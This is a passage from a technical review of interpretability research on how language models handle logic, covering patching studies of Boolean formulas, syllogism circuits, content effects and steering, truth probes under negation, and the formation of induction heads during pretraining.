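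In nearly all of the 20,000 pairs of prompts, the two versions differ only in the facts and have opposite answers. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The Llama and Mistral models were the Instruct versions, so their mechanisms could partly come from post-training. Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 64 per cent for formulas built on "A and ¬A" to nearly 100 per cent for simple ones such as "A and B".

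To find out which layers handle which part of the prompt, the researchers divided it into facts, expression and query. One layer at a time, they replaced the layer's output for one of these parts with its average output over the whole prompt. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late ones. This order held whether they replaced the output of attention, the MLP or both. The stages overlap, and a few early layers matter for all three parts.

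To test whether the order of the stages simply followed the order of the text, Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts and repeated the experiments. The facts still mattered in earlier layers than the expression, although the stages were closer together. This is fairly good evidence that the order of the stages isn't just a result of the prompt's layout.

But reversing the prompt also made the task harder. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 87 to 74 per cent. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs in which both answers were correct. For the Qwen3 models, the share of pairs kept fell from about three quarters to just over half, so the comparison between the two orders uses partly different problems. Across all models and both orders, the share ranged from 35 to 77 per cent.

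### Where the information travels

Chen and colleagues then patched the residual stream at single tokens. In one pair of prompts, A is true in both and B changes from false to true, so "(¬A or ¬B)" changes from true to false. When the facts came first, patching had its largest effects at the truth value in early layers, at the last token of the expression in middle layers, and at the last token of the query in late layers. They call these boundary tokens because each one ends a section of the prompt.

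This route had to start at the truth value, the only token that differs between the two prompts, and the information had to get close to the end of the prompt before the model could answer. The stop at the end of the expression is more informative, because it suggests that the model gathers what it needs at one position instead of leaving it spread over the expression. When the expression comes before the facts, this stop disappears, because a left-to-right model can't send information about the facts back to earlier text.

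The same limit complicates another of their findings. In middle layers, the effect of patching moves from the truth values to tokens that refer to the variables, which Chen and colleagues interpret as the model copying each truth value to its variable in the expression. They see this shift most clearly when the expression comes first, but in that order the expression can't receive information from the facts. The tokens involved must come after the facts, so the shift needs a different explanation there.

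Truth values also remained influential in late layers, particularly in harder problems. Chen and colleagues grouped the problems by rule and number of hops, and found an average correlation of 0.45 between a group's difficulty and the effect of its truth values in late layers. They suggest that the model goes back to the facts when it can't fit everything it needs into one pass. That is plausible, but difficulty explains only about a fifth of the variation in this effect. Groups with low accuracy also contain more lucky guesses, which could affect the patching results.

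Finally, they assigned heads to three roles according to their attention patterns. Splitting heads mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, transmission heads move information within a part, and fact-retrieval heads attend back to the truth values. They assigned roles to 370 of the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, whereas the circuit in Gemma-2-9B has 13 heads. Such broad categories are easier to find in several models but give less information about what any one head does.

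Ablating these heads had very different effects in different models. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, removing the top 64 fact-retrieval heads shifted the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74 toward the wrong answer. The shift was 0.72 for transmission heads, 0.39 for splitting heads and close to zero for the random control. In Llama, removing eight heads of any role lowered accuracy from 60 to about 55 per cent, and removing 64 lowered it no further. Since Llama was already close to guessing, this is weak evidence about whether its heads have these roles.

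### Do the two accounts agree?

The findings on when models process facts are consistent with a model that encodes the facts early and retrieves them late. Chen and colleagues place the facts in early layers, whereas Gemma-2-9B's fact-processing heads are in layers 24 to 26 and work only after the question. These results seem to conflict because the two groups measured different things. Disrupting the facts in early layers interferes with how the model stores "A is true", while the later heads read what it stored. Chen and colleagues also found fact-retrieval heads in middle and late layers.

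The two studies also differ in what happens before the query. In Chen and colleagues' facts-first prompts, information that affects the answer already gathers at the end of the expression, which doesn't look lazy. However, these prompts contain no competing rule, so processing the expression early doesn't risk wasted computation. Hong and colleagues' prompts contained two rules, and only the query determined which one mattered. Adding a second, irrelevant expression to Chen and colleagues' prompts would show whether the models then process the relevant one only after the query.

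The disagreement about MLPs is harder to resolve. Hong and colleagues found that patching an MLP usually scored below 0.1, except for the first MLP, which they think mainly refines the representation of each token. Chen and colleagues, however, found that replacing MLP outputs disrupted the answer, with the stages in the same order as for attention.

Part of the difference comes from the methods. Hong and colleagues changed only the question, so an MLP that does the same work for both questions would score zero, even if that work contributes to the logic. They also left the MLPs free in their sufficiency test, so the 94 per cent depends on whatever the MLPs contributed. Chen and colleagues removed everything that distinguished one position from another in a layer's output, including any general processing unrelated to logic, so their method can exaggerate an MLP's contribution to logic.

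The tasks may also matter. The first letter of Hong and colleagues' proofs is always in the prompt, and attention heads are good at finding and copying things. Chen and colleagues' models have to produce a truth value by combining others. Arithmetic is similar because the model usually has to produce a number that isn't in the prompt, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that MLP layers affected the output more than attention heads did. So perhaps models rely mostly on attention to select a fact, and more on MLPs to compute a value. Researchers could check this by patching Hong and colleagues' models as they write the final verdict on C, rather than the first letter of the proof.

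### Differences between smaller models

*Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason to doubt that all models share one mechanism. The researchers compared GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on short stories with facts, rules and a question whose answer is true, false or unknown. The models scored only 27 to 45 per cent at first, so the researchers fine-tuned them until they reached 93 to 96 per cent. The results therefore describe skills that the models mostly acquired in fine-tuning.

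The researchers set the activations of selected tokens to zero at one layer. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model could answer well when only the full stops and question marks kept their activations, and it failed when only these tokens lost them. This was true of just one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Chen and colleagues' boundary tokens are mostly not punctuation marks, so the studies don't contradict each other. But the results suggest that models differ in where they collect information.

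Zeroing so many tokens is a drastic intervention, and its results can be hard to interpret. At layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark kept its activation, but low when only the full stops lost theirs, even though this also left the question mark intact. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark's information.

Chauhan and colleagues also compared "if" rules with "all" rules. In "If Dave is nice then he is happy", they replaced the activation at "happy" with one for "great" from another prompt, then asked the model whether Dave is great. GPT-2's answer followed the replacement about 50 per cent of the time when it was made in the first layer, but only about 5 per cent by layer 6. With rules such as "All blue things are nice", the figure stayed around 40 per cent or higher in every layer of all three models. They conclude that the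 models finish processing "if" rules early but keep using "all" rules in later layers.

This conclusion is doubtful. In the last layer, a change at "nice" can't influence the answer, because no later layer can carry it to the end of the prompt. If the score is still 40 per cent there, that is probably how often the model gives the expected answer without any intervention. The questions also differ, since asking whether all blue things are great only tests whether the model can restate the rule, while the question about Dave requires it to apply one.

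In a third experiment, Chauhan and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with those of another layer and measured how much the score for the right answer changed. Layers were less interchangeable for "if" rules than for "all" rules, perhaps because "if" rules are harder. The middle layers of GPT-2 and Gemma were the hardest to replace, while DeepSeek's layers were more interchangeable. They acknowledge that their results may reflect how models process sentences in general rather than how they reason.

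### How a model might compute "and" and "or"

None of these studies explains how a pretrained model gets from two truth values and an operator to a result. Hong and colleagues found heads that attend to the operator, but not the computation that uses it. Chen and colleagues say they don't know what the MLPs compute at each stage, whether they store facts, carry out Boolean operations or combine truth values at the end.

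An MLP could certainly do it. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, shows that a single MLP can compute any Boolean function. It uses one neuron for each row of the truth table. If $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are the inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and $\xi_k$ is row $k$, a suitable neuron is

$$h_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1+\sum_i(2\xi_{k,i}-1)\,x_i-\sum_i\xi_{k,i}\Big)$$

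The neuron for row $k$ of the truth table equals 1 when the inputs match that row and 0 otherwise. The output sums the neurons for the rows where the formula is true. Palumbo and colleagues' 2-SAT solver learned something similar in training, with neurons that respond to particular assignments.

"And" and "or" need even less. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two truth values, and let $o$ be 1 for "or" and 0 for "and". The result is true exactly when at least two of these three numbers are 1, so two neurons are enough:

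$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+o-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+o-2)$$

If A is true and B is false, the sum is 2 with "or" and 1 with "and", so the formula correctly gives 1 for "or" and 0 for "and". There is no evidence that a pretrained model uses this formula, but it shows how small the computation could be, and why patching a whole MLP layer might detect the computation's effect without revealing how it works.

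A model might also avoid the truth table. It can choose the first letter of Hong and colleagues' proofs by looking for a true condition if the operator is "or" and a false one if it is "and". The three-layer model, which has no MLPs, appears to do this. The operator heads in Gemma-2-27B could control which truth value the decision heads look for, but nobody has tested this. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral could always look for a true condition in "or" problems, so their circuits are weak evidence that they distinguish "or" from "and".

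Swapping activations between formulas would help to find where the computation happens. Researchers could copy the activation at the last token of "A and B", with A true and B false, into "A or B" with both letters false. Both formulas are false, so if the answer changes to "True", the activation probably carried the two separate truth values, and later layers applied the second formula's "or" to them. Researchers could also copy from "A or B", with A true and B false, into "A and B" with both letters false. If that answer changes to "True", the activation carried either the finished result or the first formula's operator along with the truth values. Repeating the swaps layer by layer would then narrow down where the model applies the operator.

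## How models separate validity from truth and plausibility

Researchers measure content effects with syllogisms that cross validity with believability. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, give an example of each combination:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. |
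| Invalid | No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. |

Judging by belief alone gives the wrong answer only in the top right and bottom left cases, so these mixed cases are the real test of formal reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect (CE) from the accuracy $A$ in each cell:

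$$\mathrm{CE}=\tfrac12\big[(A_{\text{valid, bel.}}-A_{\text{valid, unbel.}})+(A_{\text{invalid, unbel.}}-A_{\text{invalid, bel.}})\big]$$

The score is 1 if belief alone decides the answer and 0 if belief makes no difference. They tested ten post-trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These are the results for four of them when they had to answer immediately:

| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | CE |
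|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 29% | 81% | 93% | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 61% | 68% | 98% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97% | 61% | 91% | 97% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 90% | 86% | 92% | 0.06 |

With chain of thought, the effect fell to between −0.01 and 0.15 across the ten models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also finds that most of its models do better when logic and belief agree. The percentages imply only 75 to 120 test problems per cell, which gives the content effect a standard error of about 0.03 and makes small effects hard to measure. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly warns that a competition's ranking score could penalise accurate systems too heavily when the sample was small.

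### A circuit that suppresses the middle term

A model could have a sound mechanism for syllogisms and still make these errors if what it had learned about the world interfered. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for such a mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. They gave the model the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and counted it as correct if it gave C a higher probability than B. It was correct 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

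The model starts by repeating the first premise. The prompt already contains "A are" followed by B, so attention heads in layers 9 to 12 make B more likely as the next word. These heads work like induction heads, but match two words instead of one.

Meanwhile, the model suppresses the repeated middle term. Induction heads in layers 5 to 7 detect the repetition at the second B. A head in layer 11 moves this information to the position of C, and the logit lens shows that this head lowers the logit of whatever letter it attends to. The researchers found it by replacing the second B with an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and patching activations between the two versions.

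Finally, heads in layers 14 to 18 move information from the position of C to the end of the prompt, a head in layer 19 suppresses B further, and the prediction shifts from B to C. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with their averages, the model still performed normally. Performance fell when they did the same to the circuit's heads.

This circuit mainly corrects a copying error, whereas the four groups of heads in Gemma-2-9B find a rule and then a fact. It may not depend on the logic of "all". If the second premise were "Some B are C", only B would be a valid way to complete "all A are". But B would still be repeated, so suppressing it would favour C, which would be wrong. The main task doesn't include this case.

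Kim and colleagues then tested all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for the four forms on which the model scored above 60 per cent, none of which contains a negation. The model did worse than guessing on eight forms, seven of which contain a negation.

Its accuracy was only 4 to 24 per cent on the four forms that resemble "No A are B. All C are B. Therefore, no A are". Here C comes before the second B, so a left-to-right model can't pass information about the repeated B back to C's position. That would explain the failures, but nobody has tested this explanation.

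### Does world knowledge contaminate the circuit?

Kim and colleagues also replaced the letters with words, making some arguments with true premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and others with false ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"). The circuit was necessary for both kinds but sufficient only for arguments with true premises. The researchers conclude that additional heads bring in world knowledge and contaminate the reasoning.

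The ablation doesn't quite support the idea that the additional heads only introduce bias. Removing them should then have helped the model with false premises, but its performance stayed below normal. The model evidently needs some of these heads to answer correctly, perhaps to counteract what it learned about the world in training.

A second test gives better evidence that content matters. Replacing the subject, such as "men", shouldn't affect the choice between "mortal" and "humans". When the terms were letters, the logit difference didn't change on average, but when they were words, it fell by 0.66. The effect varied a lot between prompts (standard deviation 1.27), and the experiment doesn't show which attention heads caused it.

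Kim and colleagues suspect that contamination increases with size. GPT-2's larger versions show similar suppression, but more heads contribute in complicated ways, and the largest version does worse with letters and better with words. Results from other families are mixed:

| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 40% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 30% | 31% | 43% |
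| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 81% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Both Pythia models did better with false premises, the opposite of what belief bias predicts. Pythia-1B also shows the same suppression pattern as GPT-2 Medium despite getting most answers wrong, so the pattern doesn't guarantee that a model can do the task. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5, the content effect was 0.42 at 7 billion parameters and 0.35 at 32 billion. The idea that contamination increases with model size is therefore not well supported.

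### Similar directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the content effect in the residual stream. To find a validity direction, they averaged the activations just before each answer for arguments the model classified as valid, then subtracted the average for those it classified as invalid. They found a plausibility direction in the same way by asking the model whether 1,056 separate statements were true.

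In the two main models, the cosine similarity between these directions was 0.48 to 0.64. The validity direction had a similarity of only −0.17 to 0.13 with two control directions, one for harmless versus harmful requests and one for broader versus narrower terms.

A toy calculation shows how such an overlap could cause errors. Suppose the model adds a validity signal $V$ along one direction and a plausibility signal $P$ along another, both of length one, with cosine similarity $c$. If later layers read only along the validity direction, they get

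$$\text{score}=V+cP$$

With $c = 0.6$, a valid argument with a believable conclusion ($V = 1$, $P = 1$) scores 1.6, but one with an unbelievable conclusion ($P = -1$) scores 0.4. The answer becomes wrong if the plausibility signal is more than about 1.7 times as strong as the validity signal.

To test for a causal link, the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility direction while the model judged validity, and the validity direction while it judged plausibility, always pushing against the model's original answer. This flipped more than three quarters of the answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and about half in Qwen3-4B.

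Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and plausibility directions were more similar, by about 0.06 for each 0.1 increase in similarity (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). Chain of thought reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so overlap between the directions can't fully explain the effect. In the toy calculation, written steps could help by strengthening $V$ relative to $P$.

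Part of the shared direction may simply represent a "yes" answer, since "valid" and "true" are both positive verdicts and the researchers measured activations just before the answer. That would let either vector flip both kinds of judgement. The controls don't rule this out, because neither "harmless" nor "broader term" is a yes in the same sense. A better control would be a yes-or-no question about something unrelated, such as whether a number is even.

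### Steering away from the content effect

If overlapping directions contribute to the bias, changing the activations should reduce it. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average activation during validity judgements, subtracted the average during plausibility judgements, and added 1.5 times the result to one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but overall accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. These figures imply that accuracy rose from roughly 64 to 79 per cent where validity and plausibility conflicted, but fell from 99 to about 86 per cent where they agreed.

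Qwen3-14B's accuracy apparently rose from 86.5 to 96.7 per cent. However, the paper's main results also give 96.7 per cent for this model with chain of thought, while its appendix gives 98.5 per cent for that condition, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a steering vector by subtracting activations that led to wrong answers from those that led to right ones. They tested eight models on 2,400 syllogisms. Llama 3.2 1B improved most, from 58 to 74 per cent accuracy, and its score on their measure of content effect fell from 44 to 6. The method didn't help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5-3B when they answered without examples.

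Their scale is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. A model that judges only by plausibility has gaps of 0 and 100, and so does a model that always answers "valid". A lower score can therefore mean that steering corrected a bias towards one answer, without making the model rely less on plausibility.

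For the two models that didn't improve, Valentino and colleagues found that adding the vector raised accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it raised accuracy on valid ones. They then compared each new activation with labelled examples, and added the vector if the argument looked invalid or subtracted it if the argument looked valid. Accuracy rose from 78 to 93 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B but stayed at 85 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B. So Llama's activations contained information about validity that its answers didn't fully reflect. But the gain doesn't show that the model's own reasoning improved, because a separate classifier with access to correct labels helped determine its answers.

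Steering also affected other abilities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so higher values are worse. ProntoQA tests deduction from several premises, and Rulebreakers tests whether a model detects when a formally valid inference conflicts with the facts.

| Model | Perplexity on English text | ProntoQA accuracy | Rulebreakers accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.3 → 24.8 | 50% → 54% | 40% → 39% |
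| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0 → 20.6 | 62% → 52% | 92% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6 → 15.2 | 54% → 56% | 88% → 88% |

Valentino and colleagues describe the side effects on language modelling as minimal, which is accurate for Llama but understates the effects on Gemma. Gemma's drop of ten percentage points on ProntoQA is more serious, because that task also requires deduction.

### Whether truth values combine

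To evaluate formulas about the world, a model has to recognise true statements and work out how "not", "and" and "or" affect their truth. Researchers test this by training a probe on simple statements and applying it to compound ones. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the model, not that the model uses it.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes trained on simple true and false statements also worked on negated ones. They used Llama models and six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, and counted anything above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on negations for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the post-trained version of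 Llama-3.1-70B. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones, the probes did little better than guessing even on simple statements, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had an explanation for the failures, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises: truth occupies two dimensions, and one of them depends on whether the statement contains a negation. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write the activation as

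$$h=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, $t_P$ is the one that reverses under negation, and $\mu$ is an average. A probe trained only on ordinary statements learns the sum $t_G+t_P$. On a negated statement, its score (apart from a constant) is

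$$\tau\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\tau\,\big(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\big)$$

The probe works if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels every true negated statement false and every false one true, because it mostly detects whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, regardless of the "not".

*Represented but misread* (2026) finds that a probe trained on simple statements got negated ones backwards in the base (pretrained only) versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus. Other probes could decode the truth of negated statements perfectly, but OLMo 2 used this information only weakly in its answers, and Apertus tended to rate the false statements as more true. After supervised fine-tuning, both the probe trained on simple statements and the models' answers ordered negated statements correctly. The study didn't check whether the answers followed the probe's direction on individual statements.

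In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues' probes did better than guessing on "and" and "or" statements for every topic, but on three topics they were clearly worse with "or". Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show that the model had applied the connective. If a true part adds 1 to the probe's score and a false part subtracts 1, the total is 2, 0 or −2. True "and" statements all score 2, and false ones score less. False "or" statements all score −2, and true ones score more. AUROC would therefore be perfect for each connective even if the model hadn't used either word. A better test would compare "and" with "or" for the same two parts, one true and one false.

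The models' own answers show that the connective causes real difficulty. Long and colleagues asked several post-trained models to label statements true or false:

| Model | Simple | Negated | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 94% | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

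Two of these models score close to chance on "or", although they get most of the individual facts right. How well probes transferred to new kinds of statement also varied by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on simple and negated statements transferred best around layer 16. In Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary probe's accuracy fluctuated between layers, while one that allowed for negation stayed steady from layer 21 onwards.

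### Disturbed inference or disguised belief?

These results could mean that the models have a general inference mechanism that beliefs interfere with, or that they rely on beliefs in a way that often resembles inference.

Belief alone can't explain the syllogism results. Qwen2.5-7B answered "valid" more often for valid arguments than for invalid ones, both when the conclusion was believable (100 per cent against 19 per cent) and when it was unbelievable (29 per cent against 7 per cent). GPT-2 Medium's circuit also works on arguments that use letters, about which the model has no relevant beliefs.

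But a model can be sensitive to an argument's form without making inferences. In Bertolazzi and colleagues' data, each valid argument uses one of 27 pairs of premise types from which something follows, and each invalid argument uses one of 37 from which nothing does. A model can therefore classify these arguments without reading the conclusion. Nothing follows from two negative premises, or from two premises that begin with "some". These two rules identify 28 of the 37 invalid pairs, so a model that applied them and called everything else valid would be right on 55 of the 64 pairs, or 86 per cent. Qwen3-14B scored 87 per cent when it answered immediately. It may not use these rules, but its score doesn't show that it does anything more sophisticated.

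*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) supports a version of the first reading in which two methods compete. It covers transitive inference, the ordering task on which Geerts and colleagues' copying circuit failed. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on data in which one ordering was very frequent, so the models could either rely on that ordering or work out a new one from the prompt. They expected immediate answers to follow prior knowledge and answers after more reasoning to follow the prompt. Language models showed the same pattern with real quantities such as the populations of US states. They did worse when the prompt reversed the real order, and improved when they could reason for longer.

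The evidence on syllogisms fits a competition between belief and an inference method better than it fits either simple interpretation. This competition explains why chain of thought helps even when the validity and plausibility directions stay similar. Calling the inference method a "general inference mechanism" still seems too generous, at least in GPT-2 Medium, whose circuit works reliably for only a few syllogism forms.

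### When the separation develops

No study appears to have tracked validity and plausibility separately across pretraining checkpoints, so nobody knows when models begin to distinguish them. Kim and colleagues found that activation patterns in GPT-2 Medium were almost the same before and after fine-tuning on argumentative texts, which suggests that the suppression circuit forms during pretraining but doesn't show at what point.

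The closest evidence concerns only truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained one-layer transformers on pairs of made-up facts that were usually both correct and otherwise both random. The models memorised the individual facts within a few steps, and only later developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones. This direction helps prediction because a false first statement makes the second less predictable. Real text has a weaker version of this pattern. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

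Models might learn to separate validity from truth even later, if they learn to at all. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models conflate the two because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so training does little to separate them. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, adding valid arguments with false premises and invalid arguments with true conclusions to the pretraining data of only one. If the explanation is right, that model's accuracy on such arguments should rise at an earlier checkpoint than the other's.

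## When the component parts form during pretraining

The logic circuits that researchers have traced in pretrained models are built partly from common parts, such as attention heads that match a token to an earlier copy of itself and heads that copy what they find. Researchers know when several of these parts formed in real pretraining runs. A circuit can't work before its parts exist, so these times show the earliest that any logical ability that depends on the parts could have appeared.

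### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from a longer prompt by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Early in training, the difference was under 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there, in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form a standard induction head, showed neither the rise nor the bump.

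The phase change made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". After the change, the model was worse at predicting "Potter" because it predicted that "Mrs Dursley" would repeat.

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the gain. As Olsson and colleagues point out, the model may have learned at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. So they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

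$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of $\alpha$. In "The cat sat", the key at "sat" can now include information about "cat" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change did learn to use their prompts, and deeper models learned to do so earlier than before. This is much stronger evidence than the coincidence in timing, though Olsson and colleagues consider it weak evidence for large models, which may also have other mechanisms.

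Later work made the date predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of tokens $N$ at which induction heads start to form, given $B$ sequences per batch and $C$ tokens per sequence:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each batch, this gives about 0.8 billion tokens. Predicted and observed dates correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Doubling the batch size raises the predicted number of tokens by 55 per cent but lowers the number of weight updates by 23 per cent. A date in tokens therefore depends partly on how developers set up the run, so small differences between model families may mean little.

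### What an induction head needs first

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied why the heads appear so suddenly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on short sequences containing two images, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then a third image of the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label. For a long time its accuracy was no better than guessing between the two labels in the prompt, then it rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent.

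The researchers used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they fixed chosen activations at the values they would have if one step of the mechanism already worked, and let the model learn the rest. This separated three parts:

- a first-layer head that copies a record of each token to the next position
- a match between the current token and that record
- a step that copies the label to the output

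When the model had to learn only the copying step, the loss fell smoothly from the start. The sudden drop came from learning several parts together.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac12(1-abc)^2$$

Each part gets almost no training signal until the others work, because gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate proportional to $(1-abc)\,bc$. This expression is about 0.01 when all three variables are 0.1. When $a$ is 0.1 but $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, ninety times as much.

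By the same reasoning, early copying heads could help a model learn logic. Training might plateau for a very long time if the model had to learn matching, copying and the use of truth values all at once, but with working copying heads already in place, it has fewer parts left to learn. Nobody has tested this for logic.

Singh and colleagues also found a lot of redundancy. The second layer had eight heads, and ablating the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. A model trained with only one second-layer head switched on still learned the task, whichever head it was, but took longer.

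### Heads that come and go

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, follows attention heads well beyond the phase change in three models: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion parameters, of which it uses only about one billion for each token. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, but the paper lists nine, nine and eight. The study covers only one training run of each model.

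To find induction heads, Xu used 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again at the end. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. The threshold for counting as an induction head is 50, which a head reaches if it gives B 10 per cent of its attention and other positions an average of 0.2 per cent. This test measures only where a head attends, not what it copies.

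Xu also calculated a participation ratio for each head's outputs on these sequences. Like RankMe, it estimates how many directions the activations effectively use, but it squares the singular values, so values of 2, 1 and 1 give 2.4 instead of 2.8. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while selectivity was still close to zero. Selectivity first passed the threshold at the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint, where it was 172. In all ten heads of the three final circuits, the ratio had already risen by the time the head passed the screen. But many other heads also have high ratios, so a rise shows that a head has started to specialise but not what it is specialising in.

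The screen found two thirds of the final induction heads very early in training, at 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2 per cent of the total), 10 billion in OLMo (0.3 per cent) and 41 billion in OLMoE (0.8 per cent). The final circuits have only three heads in Pythia and OLMo and four in OLMoE, so two thirds can mean just two heads.

Xu then measured the overlap between the heads that passed when the circuit first formed and those that passed at the end, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in at least one. The head counts below follow from these overlaps and from what Xu reports about individual heads.

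| Model | In both circuits | Only in the early one | Only in the final one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.29 |

Early heads were replaced only in Pythia and OLMoE. In OLMo, one head formed first and two others joined it, although the three overlaps look alike.

In Pythia, removing the three early heads that were later replaced lowered accuracy on the random sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but did not lower it at the end of training. In OLMoE, removing the corresponding heads still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end. One of these heads now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token instead of the token after that occurrence. Xu argues that this is another step of the same mechanism, so the head had changed roles within the circuit. Another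 OLMoE head, which had only ever attended to previous occurrences, also mattered for induction, although the screen for induction heads never detected it.

Xu concludes that the ability is stable while its heads change, but the accuracy figures make that stability doubtful. The finished models get only 4 to 5 per cent of these random sequences right, whereas a 10-point loss early in training is possible only if accuracy was at least 10 per cent at that stage. Performance on this test therefore seems to have fallen by more than half, perhaps because relying on a random pair seen only once rarely helps a model predict ordinary text.

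### A stable algorithm with changing heads

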